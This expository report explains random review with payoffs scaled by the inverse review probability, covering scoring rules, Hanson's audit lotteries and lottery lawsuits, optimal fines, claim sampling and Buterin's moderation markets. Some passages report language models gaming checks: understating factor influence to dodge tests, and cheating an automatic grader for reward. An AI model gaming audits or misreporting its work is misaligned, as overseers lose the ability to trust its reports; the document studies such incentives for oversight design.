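# Settling a random fraction of claims by expensive review and scaling the payoffs

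## How random review with scaled payoffs works

Random review with scaled payoffs rewards accurate statements when checking every statement would cost too much. An organiser picks a small fraction of the statements at random, a trusted reviewer judges only those, and the organiser multiplies their payoffs to make up for the unchecked ones. If one statement in a hundred is reviewed, each reviewed statement pays a hundred times the ordinary amount. An author who cares only about average earnings then has the same reason to be accurate as if every statement were checked. The economist Robin Hanson (1990) described a version for betting markets in *Could Gambling Save Science*, and related designs have since appeared in market theory, laboratory experiments, peer grading and the training of AI systems.

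Prediction markets show why review is expensive. People trade shares in an uncertain event. A "Yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a trade at 30 cents implies a forecast of 30%. Somebody must eventually decide what happened, and a wrong decision pays the wrong traders. According to *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026), platforms such as Polymarket and Kalshi face this decision in thousands of markets, on topics from cryptocurrency to sport. The LessWrong post *scaling prediction markets with meta markets* describes a smaller platform, Manifold, whose staff reviewed all of its roughly 40 real-money markets by hand. Almost all were about US elections, which government data can settle. The post argues that paid staff could not do the same if anyone could open a market, and that many topics need a specialist judge.

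AI output raises the same difficulty. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) treats a generated document as a set of claims, a few of which a reader checks at random. If a document has 40 claims and two are false, a check of five claims will miss both errors about 76% of the time. The check is therefore a poor filter, but it can still give the author a reason to be careful. The author does not know beforehand which claims the reader will pick, and a large enough penalty in the other 24% of cases can make carelessness unprofitable.

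In this report, a claim is a statement, forecast or AI answer whose correctness a reviewer could judge. A review is the reviewer's expensive, trusted judgment of a single claim, and the review probability, p, is the chance that a given claim is reviewed. Settlement means paying out bets or awarding scores according to the reviewer's verdict.

### Paying for an honest forecast

A payment scheme for mostly unreviewed claims starts from one that works when every claim is reviewed. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula that gives forecasters their highest expected payment when they report their true beliefs. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected payment.

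The quadratic score, which Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950, is the usual example. Let x be 1 if the reviewer finds the claim true and 0 if false, and let r be the probability that the forecaster reported. One version of the score is

S = 1 − (x − r)².

A forecaster who privately believes the claim with probability q expects to earn

1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)².

The term q(1 − q) reflects the claim's uncertainty and doesn't depend on the report. The last term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when r = q. Someone who thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true expects 0.79 from honestly reporting 70%, 0.75 from reporting 90%, and 0.70 from reporting 100%.

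### The expected value and its conditions

Suppose now that the organiser pays S/p with probability p and nothing otherwise. The expected payment is

p × (S/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = S.

At p = 0.01 the honest forecaster above has a 1% chance of a payment that averages 79, so the expected payment is 0.79, the same as under full review. This equality holds for every report and every outcome, so the report that was best under full review stays best. Chen, Kash and colleagues built the markets in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* on this construction. Survey statisticians use the same weighting. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson showed in 1952 that dividing each sampled value by its chance of entering the sample, then adding up the results, gives an unbiased estimate of a population total. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) point out in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that the forecaster doesn't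 need to know p, provided the organiser divides the payoff by the correct value.

That condition fails if the chance of review depends on the outcome and the organiser ignores this. For example, 20% of true claims and 10% of false ones might be reviewed, perhaps because true claims are easier to confirm, while the organiser scales all payoffs by the same factor. A forecaster who thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false should then report a two-thirds probability that it is true, because true claims are twice as likely to be reviewed.

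Reviewing some claims more often than others doesn't bias the estimate if the organiser knows each claim's probability of review. In the oversight model of *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), an auditor flags suspicious AI answers. A judge sees all the flagged answers and a random fraction of the rest, so the judged answers are not a representative sample. Suppose the auditor flags 100 of 1,000 answers, and 60 of the flagged answers and 40 of the other 900 are wrong. If the judge sees a tenth of those 900, about 64 of the 190 judged answers will be wrong, or 34%. Counting each judged unflagged answer ten times brings the estimated error rate back to the true 10%.

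The draw must also be unpredictable. Forecasters who know in advance which claims will be reviewed have reason to work only on those, where the stakes are 1/p times the intended level, and neglect the rest. So the draw has to come after the reports, and participants need reason to trust it. Hanson's list of the parties to a market includes "randomness checkers" alongside the banks and judges.

A third condition is that p exceed zero for every claim. If a claim has no chance of review, two forecasters who disagree only about that claim would expect to earn the same from any given report, so no payment rule, whatever its multiplier, can make both strictly prefer to report honestly. Chen and colleagues formalized this observation as a theorem about markets that choose between actions.

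The payment on an unreviewed claim, which the formula sets to zero, must also not vary with the report. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, consider a home exam in which students report their own scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a student whom the teacher does not call in for a supervised test can receive the reported score as a grade. Suppose the teacher tests half the students and grades those by the quadratic score. A student who expects 0.4 on the test should then report 0.9, because exaggerating raises an untested student's grade by the full amount of the exaggeration, while the quadratic penalty for a tested student starts out small. Scaling up the tested grades would reduce the exaggeration but not eliminate it.

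The result concerns expected payments to forecasters who act separately, so it does not guard against collusion. It also assumes that the reviewer's verdict is reliable enough to settle claims.

### Two purposes of the scaling

When every claim has the same review probability p, honest reporting is optimal even without scaling. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* that the quadratic score remains strictly proper under any fixed and positive review probability. But if the organiser pays the unscaled score S on reviewed claims, a misreport lowers the expected payoff by p(r − q)² instead of (r − q)², so the incentive to report honestly is weaker by a factor of p.

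That shrinkage matters when accuracy costs money. Suppose the organiser pays $100 times the quadratic score, and a forecaster who starts at 50% can learn the truth through $10 worth of research. If every claim is reviewed, the expected payment is $75 without the research and $100 with it, so the research is worthwhile. If only 1% of claims are reviewed and payments are not scaled up, the research adds only 25 cents to the expected payment, so a sensible forecaster skips it and honestly reports 50%. Multiplying the payments by 100 restores the expected gain to $25.

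Contract theory gives the same multiplier. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calculates the smallest bonus that will induce an AI agent to make a costly effort as c/(sΔ), where c is the cost of the effort, Δ is the amount by which effort raises the chance of success, and s is the strength of verification. If effort costs $1 and raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points, a $2 bonus is enough when verification is certain, but a $40 bonus is needed when only one success in twenty is detected. In the model, the employer never pays a bonus larger than the task is worth. If this task is worth $30, no bonus the employer would pay is large enough when verification is weaker than about 7%.

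The largest payment also has a lower bound. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) puts the minimum budget for a single task at twice the cost of effort divided by the chance that effort reveals the answer. For a claim with even odds, the factor of two arises because a forecaster who knows nothing can expect half the top payment by guessing, so only the other half rewards work. If $10 of research always reveals the answer, the top payment must be at least $20 under full review, and at least $2,000 if the reviewer checks one claim in a hundred and the rest pay nothing.

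The scaling can apply to penalties as well as rewards. One scheme that Meir and colleagues compare tests each student with a small probability ε and gives a grade of −2/ε to anyone the test shows to have exaggerated. A student with no competence who claims a perfect score expects a grade of (1 − ε) − 2, which is below −1, so exaggerating is not worthwhile however rare the tests are. But testing one student in a hundred would require a penalty grade of −200, which no school can give. Under their optimal scheme, a tighter limit on the penalty requires more testing. In the version that gives nobody a free minimum grade, if the worst permitted grade is −ξ, the teacher must test a student who reports t with probability t/(t + ξ). For a report of 1, a worst grade of −99 allows one test in a hundred, while a worst grade of −1 requires one in two. Under limited liability, where no grade may fall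 below zero, the teacher must test everyone who reports a positive score.

When the review probability depends on the report, scaling the payoffs is also needed to keep reports honest. Zhang and colleagues asked language models to state, from 0 to 1, how far each part of a question had influenced their answer. A verifier can test such a statement by replacing that part and seeing whether the answer changes. Each test requires another call to the model. If the verifier saves calls by concentrating on the parts that the model rates as important, the model can avoid tests by understating their influence. This improves its expected score because the score is a pure penalty, the squared gap between stated and measured influence, and the measurement is noisy, so even an honest statement loses a little on average when it is tested. A simulated agent that maximized its expected score reported 36.9%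 of the parts as having no influence. When Zhang and colleagues added a bonus for each reported part that was selected for a test, the agent instead claimed an influence of about 0.39 for parts that had none. With a fixed review probability, adding a constant to every score would not have changed the best report.

Dividing each score by the probability of testing that resulted from the report cancels the distortion. Chen and colleagues prove this for decision markets, where forecasts help determine what gets settled. Zhang and colleagues instead reserved 10% of the tests for factors picked regardless of the report, and the simulated agent then reported truthfully in about 98% of cases. Division also requires some such reserve, because under Zhang and colleagues' original rule a factor rated at zero had no chance of being tested. It is less clear how far real models respond to these incentives.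 Five commercial models switched almost without exception between understatement and honesty when they saw a table of expected payoffs, but did so much less when they had only a description of the testing rule.

### Variance

The price of the method is the spread of the payments. The expected square of the payment is p × E[S²]/p², or E[S²]/p, and the variance is therefore

E[S²]/p − (E[S])².

At p = 0.01, even a sure reward of $1 for an honest claim becomes a 1% chance of $100, with a variance of 99 and a standard deviation of about $9.95. Someone who submits 100 such claims has a 37% chance of earning nothing. Over n claims with independent draws, the standard deviation of the average payment, relative to its mean, is √(99/n). It falls to 10% only at 9,900 claims, about 99 of which will be reviewed. For small p, a relative error of 10% takes roughly 100 reviews and an error of 1% takes roughly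 10,000, almost regardless of p. A platform with a large volume of claims can tolerate this variation, but a forecaster with a dozen claims is in effect holding a dozen lottery tickets. A forecaster who dislikes risk will value them at less than their expected worth and may also distort the reports. A large volume of claims doesn't reduce the relative variation if a single draw determines whether a whole batch is reviewed.

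Part of the variance is avoidable. The variance can also be written as Var(S)/p + (1/p − 1)(E[S])², and the second term comes from the average level of the score, which gives no incentive by itself. An organiser can pay a fixed amount m on every claim and add (S − m)/p on the reviewed ones. The expected payment is still S, and if m equals the average score, the second term disappears. With the sure reward of $1, every honest claimant then receives $1 whether or not the claim is reviewed. The risk now falls on dishonest claimants, because a claim that deserves nothing receives 1 − 1/p on review, which is a fine of $99. The organiser must be able to collect this fine.

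Fines in AI training are only numbers, so they can't bankrupt anyone. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, used scaled payoffs on small language models that had learned to cheat on a cheap automatic test. In their arithmetic task, a pass earned 1.2, a cheat was meant to earn −0.8 on average, and a stronger check covered 28% of the passes. A cheat caught by that check received 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28, or about −5.94, which makes the expected reward for cheating −0.8. Cheating fell, but accuracy on new problems ended 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points below that of a rival design with the same budget. The rival design gave caught cheats a fixed −0.8 and first checked the groups of answers with the fewest passes.

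Besides noise, the loss could also come from the training algorithm, which rescales rewards within each group of answers and so breaks the exact match with a full audit. But a different correction that keeps the match still lost 8.0 to 11.5 points, while a full audit stayed within about two points of the rival design. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the randomness of the estimate and to how the audits were distributed across groups.

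### Three ways to settle a bet

With bets, the organiser has to decide what happens to the stakes on claims that aren't reviewed. For example, a share might cost π and pay $1 if the claim proves true.

Under the refund rule, the buyer of an unreviewed share gets π back, and reviewed shares settle at their ordinary size. The buyer can lose at most π per share, and only after a review. According to Chen and colleagues, Hanson's decision markets treat forecasts about untaken actions the same way, by voiding the markets on those actions.

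The betting counterpart of the scaled score divides a buyer's gains and losses by the review probability p. Someone who buys a share at price π neither gains nor loses if the claim is not reviewed. If it is reviewed, he gains (1 − π)/p when the claim is found true and loses π/p when it is found false.

Under the gambled-asset rule, buyers get no refund. An unreviewed share becomes worthless, and a reviewed share pays 1/p if the claim is true. The buyer can again lose at most π, but does so in most draws. Hanson's original audit lottery follows this rule. In his example, a market holds $10, too little to pay a judge, and gambles it for $50. If the gamble loses, all the shares are worthless and no judging is needed. Wang and Pfeiffer later developed shares of this type for decision markets and proved that paying 1/p per share gives each trade the same expected payoff as the scaled score.

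The table shows the profit on one share for a buyer who pays 60 cents and thinks the claim is 70% likely to be true, when the claim has a 1% chance of being reviewed.

| Rule | No review | Review, claim true | Review, claim false | Expected profit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | $0 | +$0.40 | −$0.60 | $0.001 | $0.05 |
| Scaled gains and losses | $0 | +$40 | −$60 | $0.10 | $4.69 |
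| Gambled asset | −$0.60 | +$99.40 | −$0.60 | $0.10 | $8.34 |

The refund rule is the safest but gives the weakest incentive. Buying is still profitable exactly when the buyer's belief exceeds the price, so the rule doesn't push the price toward a false value. But an expected profit of a tenth of a cent will hardly cover the interest on 60 cents while the buyer waits, let alone any research, so a wrong price may go uncorrected.

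Scaling gains and losses restores the incentive in theory, but the organiser may be unable to collect the losses. A buyer of this 60-cent share must be able to pay $60. Suppose he owns only $5 and the organiser takes no collateral. He can then win $40 or lose $5, so he expects to profit whenever he thinks the claim is more than 11% likely, even though the price implies 60%. Demanding the full $60 in advance fixes this but shuts out traders with good information and little money.

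Wang and Pfeiffer consider it an advantage of their shares that a trader can lose no more than the purchase price. The $60 needed to back one share under scaled gains and losses buys a hundred shares under the gambled-asset rule. However, the buyer loses his stake 99.3% of the time, and the organiser takes on a liability. A "true" share and a "false" share together cost $1, and one of them pays $100 if their claim is drawn. The other $99 has to come from stakes on claims that weren't drawn, or from an outside party willing to take the other side of the gamble.

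## Hanson's lotteries for bets and lawsuits

Hanson devised the audit lottery so that small markets could afford good judges. He wanted people to bet on scientific questions, such as the mass of the neutrino, and the public to read the prices as a measure of expert opinion. A careful verdict on such a question can easily cost more than the total amount bet.

### The audit lottery

Hanson explains the procedure with a bet on the weather. John and Mary each bet $5 on whether it will rain on Monday. A bank holds the $10 and issues two tradable coupons, one worth $10 if it rains and the other worth $10 if it doesn't. A meteorologist will judge the bet for $5, but the market's rules cap the judge's fee at 10% of the money bet, which here is $1.

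So the market gambles its whole $10 for a one-in-five chance of $50, which is a fair bet. If it wins, every coupon becomes worth five times as much, and 10% of the market, now $5, pays the meteorologist for a verdict. The correct coupon then pays the remaining $45. If the market loses, all the coupons are worthless. The correct coupon therefore pays $9 on average, the same as if the meteorologist had worked for $1.

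The probability of review equals the amount the market may spend on judging a bet divided by the judge's fee, here $1/$5. A panel of experts charging $5,000 would hear one such bet in 5,000, and traders would still lose only 10% on average. Hanson concludes that a market could pay for very thorough judging, even for jurors from several cultures who first train in the relevant specialty.

Somebody outside the market has to supply the other $40. The market accepts the best odds offered by a party that the randomness checker has approved. That party keeps the $10 if the market loses, so it would profit from a rigged draw.

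Traders who dislike the extra risk can put money into a side pot, which bets on the opposite result of the same draw. Suppose a coupon trades at $5 just before the draw. Ignoring the judge's fee, it will be worth $25 if the market wins the draw and nothing if it loses. An owner who puts $20 into the pot gets $25 back if the market loses, so after subtracting the $20, the owner has $5 either way. This insurance ties up $4 of capital for each dollar of coupon protected. At a review probability of 1%, it would tie up $99.

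Full insurance turns the gambled-asset rule into the rule of scaled gains and losses. John, who paid $5 for his coupon, breaks even if there is no review and gains or loses $25 if there is one. The $25 is his $5 divided by the review probability.

The judge's fee also gives traders a reason to leave early. The bank will exchange a complete pair of coupons for $10 at any time before the judging date. If John and Mary wait, they can expect only $9 between them, so both can gain if one sells to the other. Hanson expects most traders to have left by the time a question reaches a judge. He also suggests "argue lotteries", which have no judge and concentrate the money on a few markets, giving people more reason to examine and discuss those questions.

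### Rare fines, risk and limited wealth

For the audit lottery, Hanson cites a 1983 textbook, *An Introduction to Law and Economics*, by the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky. Scholars in that field had been studying a similar substitution in law enforcement since 1968, when the economist Gary Becker published a formal model of crime and punishment. In the simplest version of the model, an offender cares only about the average fine, which is the probability of being caught times the amount. If the police halve their patrols and the courts double the fine, the average stays the same and the state saves half the cost of patrolling. The same step can be repeated, so the cheapest policy is the largest fine that offenders can pay, imposed as rarely as deterrence allows.

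In ordinary policing, nobody announces the probability of being caught. In *Random Sampling of and in Adjudications*, the law professor Michael Abramowicz describes a proposal by Robert Jackson and David Rosenberg to make that probability explicit. An environmental regulator would inspect one randomly chosen source of pollution at each company and multiply any fine by the number of sources the company owns. The company's average liability would be the same as under full inspection, provided it could not predict which source would be inspected. A company that disliked the risk could pay for more inspections and face a smaller multiplier. Abramowicz expects that few large companies would pay to have every source inspected.

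Polinsky and Shavell (1979), in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, showed that the case for extreme fines depends on indifference to risk. Logarithmic utility is a standard model of risk aversion in which losing half of one's wealth is equally bad at every level of wealth. Under this model, a driver with $2,000 would pay about $14 to avoid a 1% chance of a $1,000 fine, which costs $10 on average. If the fine is $1,900 and the chance is 1 in 190, the average cost is still $10, but the driver would pay about $31 to avoid it.

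Rare, large fines frighten people more than frequent, smaller ones with the same average payment, so they deter more people. But some drivers will double-park whatever the fine, because they have an emergency. They bear a risk that costs them the equivalent of $14 or $31, while the state collects $10 on average. Moderate fines with more frequent checks can therefore be better overall, even though the checks cost money.

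*The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (1989) extends the argument to acts that society would like to stop entirely, such as tax evasion. Stopping everyone would cost too much, so some people will still evade tax and bear the risk of a fine. The state may do better to set the fine below the maximum. It may also do better to enforce the law more than deterrence alone would justify, because fewer people then offend and bear the risk.

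Limited wealth restricts the substitution even for people who don't mind risk. Nobody can lose more than they own, a constraint that economists call limited liability. If an offence brings a gain of $10 and the offender owns $2,000, the state must catch at least one offence in 200 to deter it, because even a $10,000 fine would collect only $2,000. If the fine for a small offence already takes everything, a serious offence can't be fined more heavily, so somebody who has committed the small one has no further reason to avoid the serious one. In a later survey of law enforcement, Polinsky and Shavell discuss both this loss of "marginal deterrence" and the cost of finding out what offenders own.

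### Double-or-nothing lawsuits

Seven years after the audit lottery, Hanson applied a similar device to the courts in *Double or Nothing Lawsuits* (1997). It makes sense to spend $10,000 on a lawsuit if a neighbour drives a truck through your living room and does $50,000 of damage, but not if the neighbour's party keeps you awake and you put the harm at $50. The neighbour knows you won't sue over the party and so has no legal reason to turn the music down.

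Under Hanson's scheme, the victim writes a short complaint and takes it to a public randomizing office. The office tosses a coin and either declares the complaint worthless or doubles its value, so a court that finds $50 of damage will award $100. If the complaint becomes worthless, the neighbour gets a record of this to use as a defence if sued again over the same party. The victim may repeat the gamble as often as he likes. After ten tosses, a $50 claim has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being worth $51,200, which is enough to justify a trial.

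Hanson expects that few people would go through with the gamble, because both sides would rather settle. Suppose the victim is sure to win and each side would spend $10,000 on a trial. After ten doublings, the lottery is worth an average of ($51,200 − $10,000)/1,024, or about $40, to the victim, and costs the neighbour an average of ($51,200 + $10,000)/1,024, or about $60. Both are better off settling for any amount in between. Trials would cost less than $20 per complaint on average, compared with $20,000 if every complaint went to court.

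Repeated doubling could cost the neighbour his life savings over a trivial harm, but Hanson doubts that the law needs to limit the number of doublings, since victims would have their own reason to stop. A victim with a $50,000 claim against somebody who has $70,000 would be foolish to double it, because he would exchange $50,000 for an even chance of $70,000.

The neighbour is less protected than this argument may suggest, because the victim has reason to stop doubling the claim only when it approaches everything the neighbour owns. By then, losing in court would ruin the neighbour. The scheme also fails against poor defendants. If the neighbour owns $5,000 and a trial costs the victim $10,000, no number of doublings makes the suit worth bringing, and the neighbour again has no reason to settle.

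Hanson would also let defendants double the suit if they showed they could pay the maximum damages. A rich defendant could then keep tossing the coin until the suit had almost certainly become worthless. Each toss would halve the victim's chance of an award and double its size, leaving the average award unchanged.

According to Abramowicz, James Miller had a similar idea at about the same time. He suggested in January 1997 that the two sides in a lawsuit might agree to toss a coin for double damages, or to go to trial with any small probability and multiply the verdict accordingly. Such agreements would be rare for small harms, because a defendant who expects the victim to give up has no reason to accept. In 2005 David Rosenberg and Steven Shavell proposed a compulsory coin toss for every lawsuit, which would halve the number of filed suits that go to trial. They declined to go beyond a factor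 of two because of the risk to both sides. Abramowicz suspects that even this version would attract new lawsuits, since suing would become cheaper on average.

### Hanson's later versions

Abramowicz also faults Hanson's essay for ignoring whether people could find the money. Hanson had by then offered a remedy in his post *Double Or Nothing Lawsuits, Ten Years On* (2007). The victim would have to declare a maximum amount of damage, perhaps with a proportional fee, and the accused could put money into a pot that doubles whenever the suit does. If someone accused of causing $50 of damage deposited $50 and the suit survived ten doublings, the pot would hold $51,200.

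*Lottery Lawsuits, For Small Harm Law*, which Hanson wrote 25 years after the original essay, develops this into a full procedure. A shopper finds a $100 scratch on her car, photographs it together with the licence plate of the car beside it, and files a claim through a phone app. The other driver can pay, offer a settlement, or dispute the claim by depositing $100, in which case the shopper must also deposit $100. Each names a probability, and the office uses the smaller one, say 1 in 1,000, for a single draw that covers both deposits. In 999 cases out of 1,000, both deposits are lost and the matter is closed. Otherwise each deposit grows to $100,000, and the two can settle or go to trial. If the court finds that the driver did the damage, the driver's $100,000 goes to the shopper. If it finds the claim frivolous, the shopper's $100,000 goes to the driver.

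The deposits solve the problem of limited liability, because a driver who did the damage loses exactly $100 whether or not the claim goes to trial, and never has to pay $100,000. The risk falls instead on whoever is in the right. An honest shopper gains $100 on average, but in 999 cases out of 1,000 she loses her deposit and gets nothing for the scratch. A driver who would win at trial without proving the claim frivolous breaks even on average, but also loses $100 in nearly every case. So the scheme can deter careless drivers, but it doesn't compensate most of the people whose cars they scratch.

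Hanson's answer is to let people sell their claims or insure against the draw. He also suggests a lower limit on the probability, which the procedure needs because the side that minds risk less can otherwise force very long odds on the other. A reader of the post objected that people would have to weigh complicated odds before deciding to sue, which would disadvantage the less privileged.

Hanson wrote in 2007 that he had seen no interest in the idea and that the few reactions had been negative, which surprised him. People did not seem to want the law to discourage small harms, and he asked why they then wanted it to discourage large ones. The only practical use he mentions, in a note from September 2024, is by a firm that uses a related idea to validate datasets.

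### Selling claims before the draw

A market for claims could let ordinary people avoid the lottery. Abramowicz (2021), in *Random Selection for Scaling Standards*, imagines a government that has passed a climate law and wants to compensate everyone the law hurts unusually badly. Coal miners would be easy to identify, but the staff of a diner where the miners eat might also deserve compensation, and no agency could hold millions of careful hearings.

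In his scheme, the government sets aside a fixed fund of, say, $1 trillion. Everyone with a claim must sell it to an intermediary, a company that buys claims in bulk. The government later draws perhaps 1,000 claims, and a panel of judges examines each one at length and decides what it is worth. The intermediaries that own the drawn claims divide the entire fund in proportion to the verdicts, and the owners of all other claims receive nothing. Because a strong claim would win a larger share if drawn, intermediaries should pay more for it, and competition should push the price close to the claim's average value minus the intermediaries' costs. A miner would get a guaranteed payment right away, and a person with a baseless claim would struggle to find a buyer.

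The government could instead pay each drawn claim its assessed value divided by the probability of selection. Abramowicz generally prefers the fixed fund, because it lets the legislature set the total cost. But unlike inverse-probability scaling, dividing a fixed fund favours small claims. If the government drew only two claims and both were tiny, they would still share the whole fund. In a simulation of 1,000 claims with evenly spread values, drawing two gave the smallest claim on average 6.46 times its fair share and the largest 69%. With 100 draws, the distortion fell to about 1%.

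A claim that deserves most of the fund will almost certainly not be drawn, and if it is, it cannot receive more than the whole fund. Abramowicz would let its owner divide it into many shares, each with its own chance of selection. A filing fee would discourage people from submitting trivial claims or dividing theirs too finely.

### Does pooling remove the risk?

The intermediaries now bear the risk of the draw. Abramowicz suggests that the government could insure them at fair odds. For example, a claim worth $100,000 might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being drawn and pay $100 million if it is. The intermediary could post a bond of $99.9 million, which it forfeits if the claim is drawn, and receive $100,000 from the government if it isn't. This removes the risk of the draw, but it works like Hanson's side pot and needs the same enormous capital. Abramowicz accepts that no company could post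 such a bond on each of thousands of claims. He relies mainly on large portfolios of claims, with insurance against bad luck across the whole portfolio.

How much a portfolio reduces risk depends on how many of its claims the government draws. Suppose the government draws 1,000 claims of equal value, so that each pays $1 billion. An intermediary that owns 1% of all claims expects to have ten drawn, with a standard deviation of about 31% of its expected revenue. One that owns 10% expects to have 100 drawn, with a standard deviation of about 9.5%. Pooling alone therefore reduces risk most when a few companies own most of the claims, but the sellers need many companies to compete for them.

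Financial markets can ease this conflict. The fund is fixed, so whatever one intermediary loses through bad luck, the others gain. An investor who owns the same fraction of every intermediary would bear no risk from the draw. Smaller companies could then survive, as long as enough of their capital came from such investors.

The intermediaries also face risk from the verdicts, because nobody knows exactly how the judges will value a claim, and each drawn claim carries the stakes of a thousand or more. A large portfolio averages out the quirks of individual judges, but it offers less protection if the judges decide that a whole group, such as the diner staff, deserves nothing, since that affects every such claim. Under full review, the claimants would bear the same risk. In *Scaling Standards*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Abramowicz adds that the government should ideally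 choose the judges only after the intermediaries have bought the claims. Buyers would then have to base their prices on the average of the possible panels, so one panel's political leanings would matter less to claimants.

So pooling can free claimants from the risk and leave investors with little of it, but somebody still has to assess every claim. Abramowicz acknowledges that his scheme moves this work from the government to private buyers, who may discriminate and need not explain a low offer. The scheme also requires a payer who is certain to have the money. A government can promise $1 billion for a single claim, but a neighbour who gave a loud party would need insurance or a deposit of the kind Hanson suggests. Abramowicz recommends starting with a small trial.

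### How much would a bettor stake?

Bettors can reduce their risk more simply by betting less, which Hanson saw as the main limit on audit lotteries. He wrote that few people would stake so much on one question that they might win far more than they own, and that they won't bother to bet if the stake that avoids this is too small.

The effect can be calculated for a bettor with logarithmic utility. Suppose she owns $10,000, thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, and can buy shares at 50 cents, so that she wins or loses the amount of her stake. Under the refund rule with review probability p, a stake of x gives her an expected utility of

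p[0.8 ln(10,000 + x) + 0.2 ln(10,000 − x)] + (1 − p) ln(10,000).

Only the part in square brackets depends on x, so p doesn't affect the best stake. Setting the derivative of that part to zero gives 0.8/(10,000 + x) = 0.2/(10,000 − x), so x = $6,000. She bets 60% of her wealth whether the organiser reviews every claim or one in a hundred.

Under scaled gains and losses, a review turns a nominal stake of s into s/p. She still wants $6,000 at risk if there is a review, so at p = 0.01 she stakes $60, or 0.6% of her wealth. Under the gambled-asset rule, she thinks she has a 0.8% chance of being paid, and each dollar staked returns $200 if she is. Her best stake is about $30, or 0.3% of her wealth.

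| Rule | Stake | No review | Review, claim true | Review, claim false | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | $6,000 | n/a | +$6,000 | −$6,000 | $3,600 |
| Refund, p = 0.01 | $6,000 | $0 | +$6,000 | −$6,000 | $36 |
| Scaled gains and losses, p = 0.01 | $60 | $0 | +$6,000 | −$6,000 | $36 |
| Gambled asset, p = 0.01 | $30 | −$30 | +$6,000 | −$30 | $18 |

Scaling makes no difference to this bettor, because she divides her stake by 100 to offset the organiser's multiplying it by 100, which leaves her with the same gains and losses as under the refund rule. This doesn't depend on logarithmic utility. Anyone who can freely choose the stake and can cover the same losses under both rules will put the same amount at risk in a review. The gambled-asset rule halves her expected profit, because she now also loses money in most draws. A side pot at fair odds would restore the $36,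 since full insurance turns her position into scaled gains and losses. Without the side pot, though, the rule ties up only $30 of her money instead of $6,000.

She therefore has less reason to do research. If she would otherwise have believed the market price and not bet, the information that led her to 80% is worth $3,600 in expected profit under full review and at most $36 when the organiser reviews one claim in a hundred. No multiplier can make up the difference, because she adjusts her stake to cancel the multiplier's effect.

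Scaling can still help when something other than her attitude to risk limits the bet. If other traders will sell her only $20 worth of shares, she risks $20 under full review. With scaled gains and losses at p = 0.01, she risks $2,000 if the claim is reviewed. She accepts this because she is willing to risk $6,000, and her expected profit stays at $12 instead of falling to 12 cents, as it would without scaling. John and Mary's $10 market is an example of such a limited bet.

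The scaling therefore matters most for payments whose size the recipients can't choose, such as a forecaster's score, a fee for an answer, or damages set by a court. They can't lower the variance by reducing a stake, so they have to bear it or find someone to insure them against it.

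## Buterin's proposals for forum posts and public funding

Hanson designed his lotteries for scientific questions and small legal claims. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, applied random review to a smaller question, the quality of a single post on an internet forum. His two designs follow the refund rule, so neither scales the payoffs.

### Votes that are bets

Users of the discussion site Reddit vote comments up or down, and the votes affect which comments others see. In *Applications of Security Deposits and Prediction Markets*, Buterin (2015) noted that a bad comment could stay on the front page for an hour or two before enough people voted it down. If votes worked faster, a vocal minority could use them to censor others. Moderators could step in, but many users distrust central control.

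His remedy, which drew on ideas from Vlad Zamfir, was to turn every vote into a bet. Each comment gets its own market on whether a panel of moderators would call it good. The author must place the first bet, in favour of the comment, and later votes move the price. The site shows comments with high prices more prominently, and for 99% of comments the market has no other effect. The panel judges the remaining 1% as good, bad or a score in between, and bettors on those comments are paid according to how well they predicted the verdict.

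The author's compulsory bet works like a refundable deposit, and it is a weak deterrent because most deposits are refunded. A spammer who stakes $1 loses it only if the panel sees the comment, which has a 1% chance of happening, so each spam comment costs a cent on average. To raise the average cost to $1, the site would have to demand a $100 deposit or multiply the loss by 100.

Buterin also considered having a small part of a very large panel judge each comment, which would settle every market. The group judging a comment would have to be large enough that its members couldn't practically conspire to bet on their own verdict.

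### Even-odds bets on a moderator's verdict

By 2018, scammers had overrun discussions of cryptocurrency on Twitter. Buterin's *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs* (2018) proposed a simpler market to remove spam, scams and impersonations. A moderator, whom he calls Doug, might have time to judge fewer than 0.01% of posts, a day or two after they appear. Meanwhile, anyone can bet at even odds on how Doug would judge a post. If supporters of a post stake 40 ether, Ethereum's currency, and opponents stake 30, each supporter risks only 0.75 for every ether staked, so the two sides risk equal amounts. Apps can hide any post with more money against it than for it. If Doug never judges the post, everyone gets their money back.

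Anyone who thinks Doug is more likely than not to approve a post should bet that he will. The totals therefore show which side has bet more money, but not how likely approval is. That may be enough to identify obvious spam. On matters of taste, Buterin thought votes should express the community's own opinion instead of its guess about a moderator's.

Even odds also give nobody a reason to vote early, although the aim is speed. Buterin's alternative was an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and raises it as people buy. Early buyers get the best price, but somebody has to fund the program. He suggested doing this by giving the first bettors slightly worse than even odds.

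Doug could choose posts uniformly at random, or with a probability proportional to the money bet on them. Suppose he judges one of 10,000 posts, of which 9,900 have $10 bet on them and 100 have $1,000. Under a uniform draw, the post he judges has about $20 on it on average. Under a proportional draw, the average is about $500, because he gets one of the $1,000 posts about half the time. The same amount of work then settles about 25 times as much money, but a $10 post's chance of review falls by half, to about 1 in 20,000. Bettors can also influence a proportional draw. Someone confident of winning could place equal extra bets on both sides, which would largely cancel out but make a review more likely.

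### What an unscaled bet earns

Suppose a reader places a $10 bet at even odds and expects to win 60% of the time. If Doug judged every post, the bet would earn $2 on average. If he judges one post in 10,000, it earns an average of $0.0002, and the reader would need 5,000 such bets to expect a profit of $1. At an interest rate of 4% a year, tying up $10 for two days costs about $0.0022, or eleven times the expected profit.

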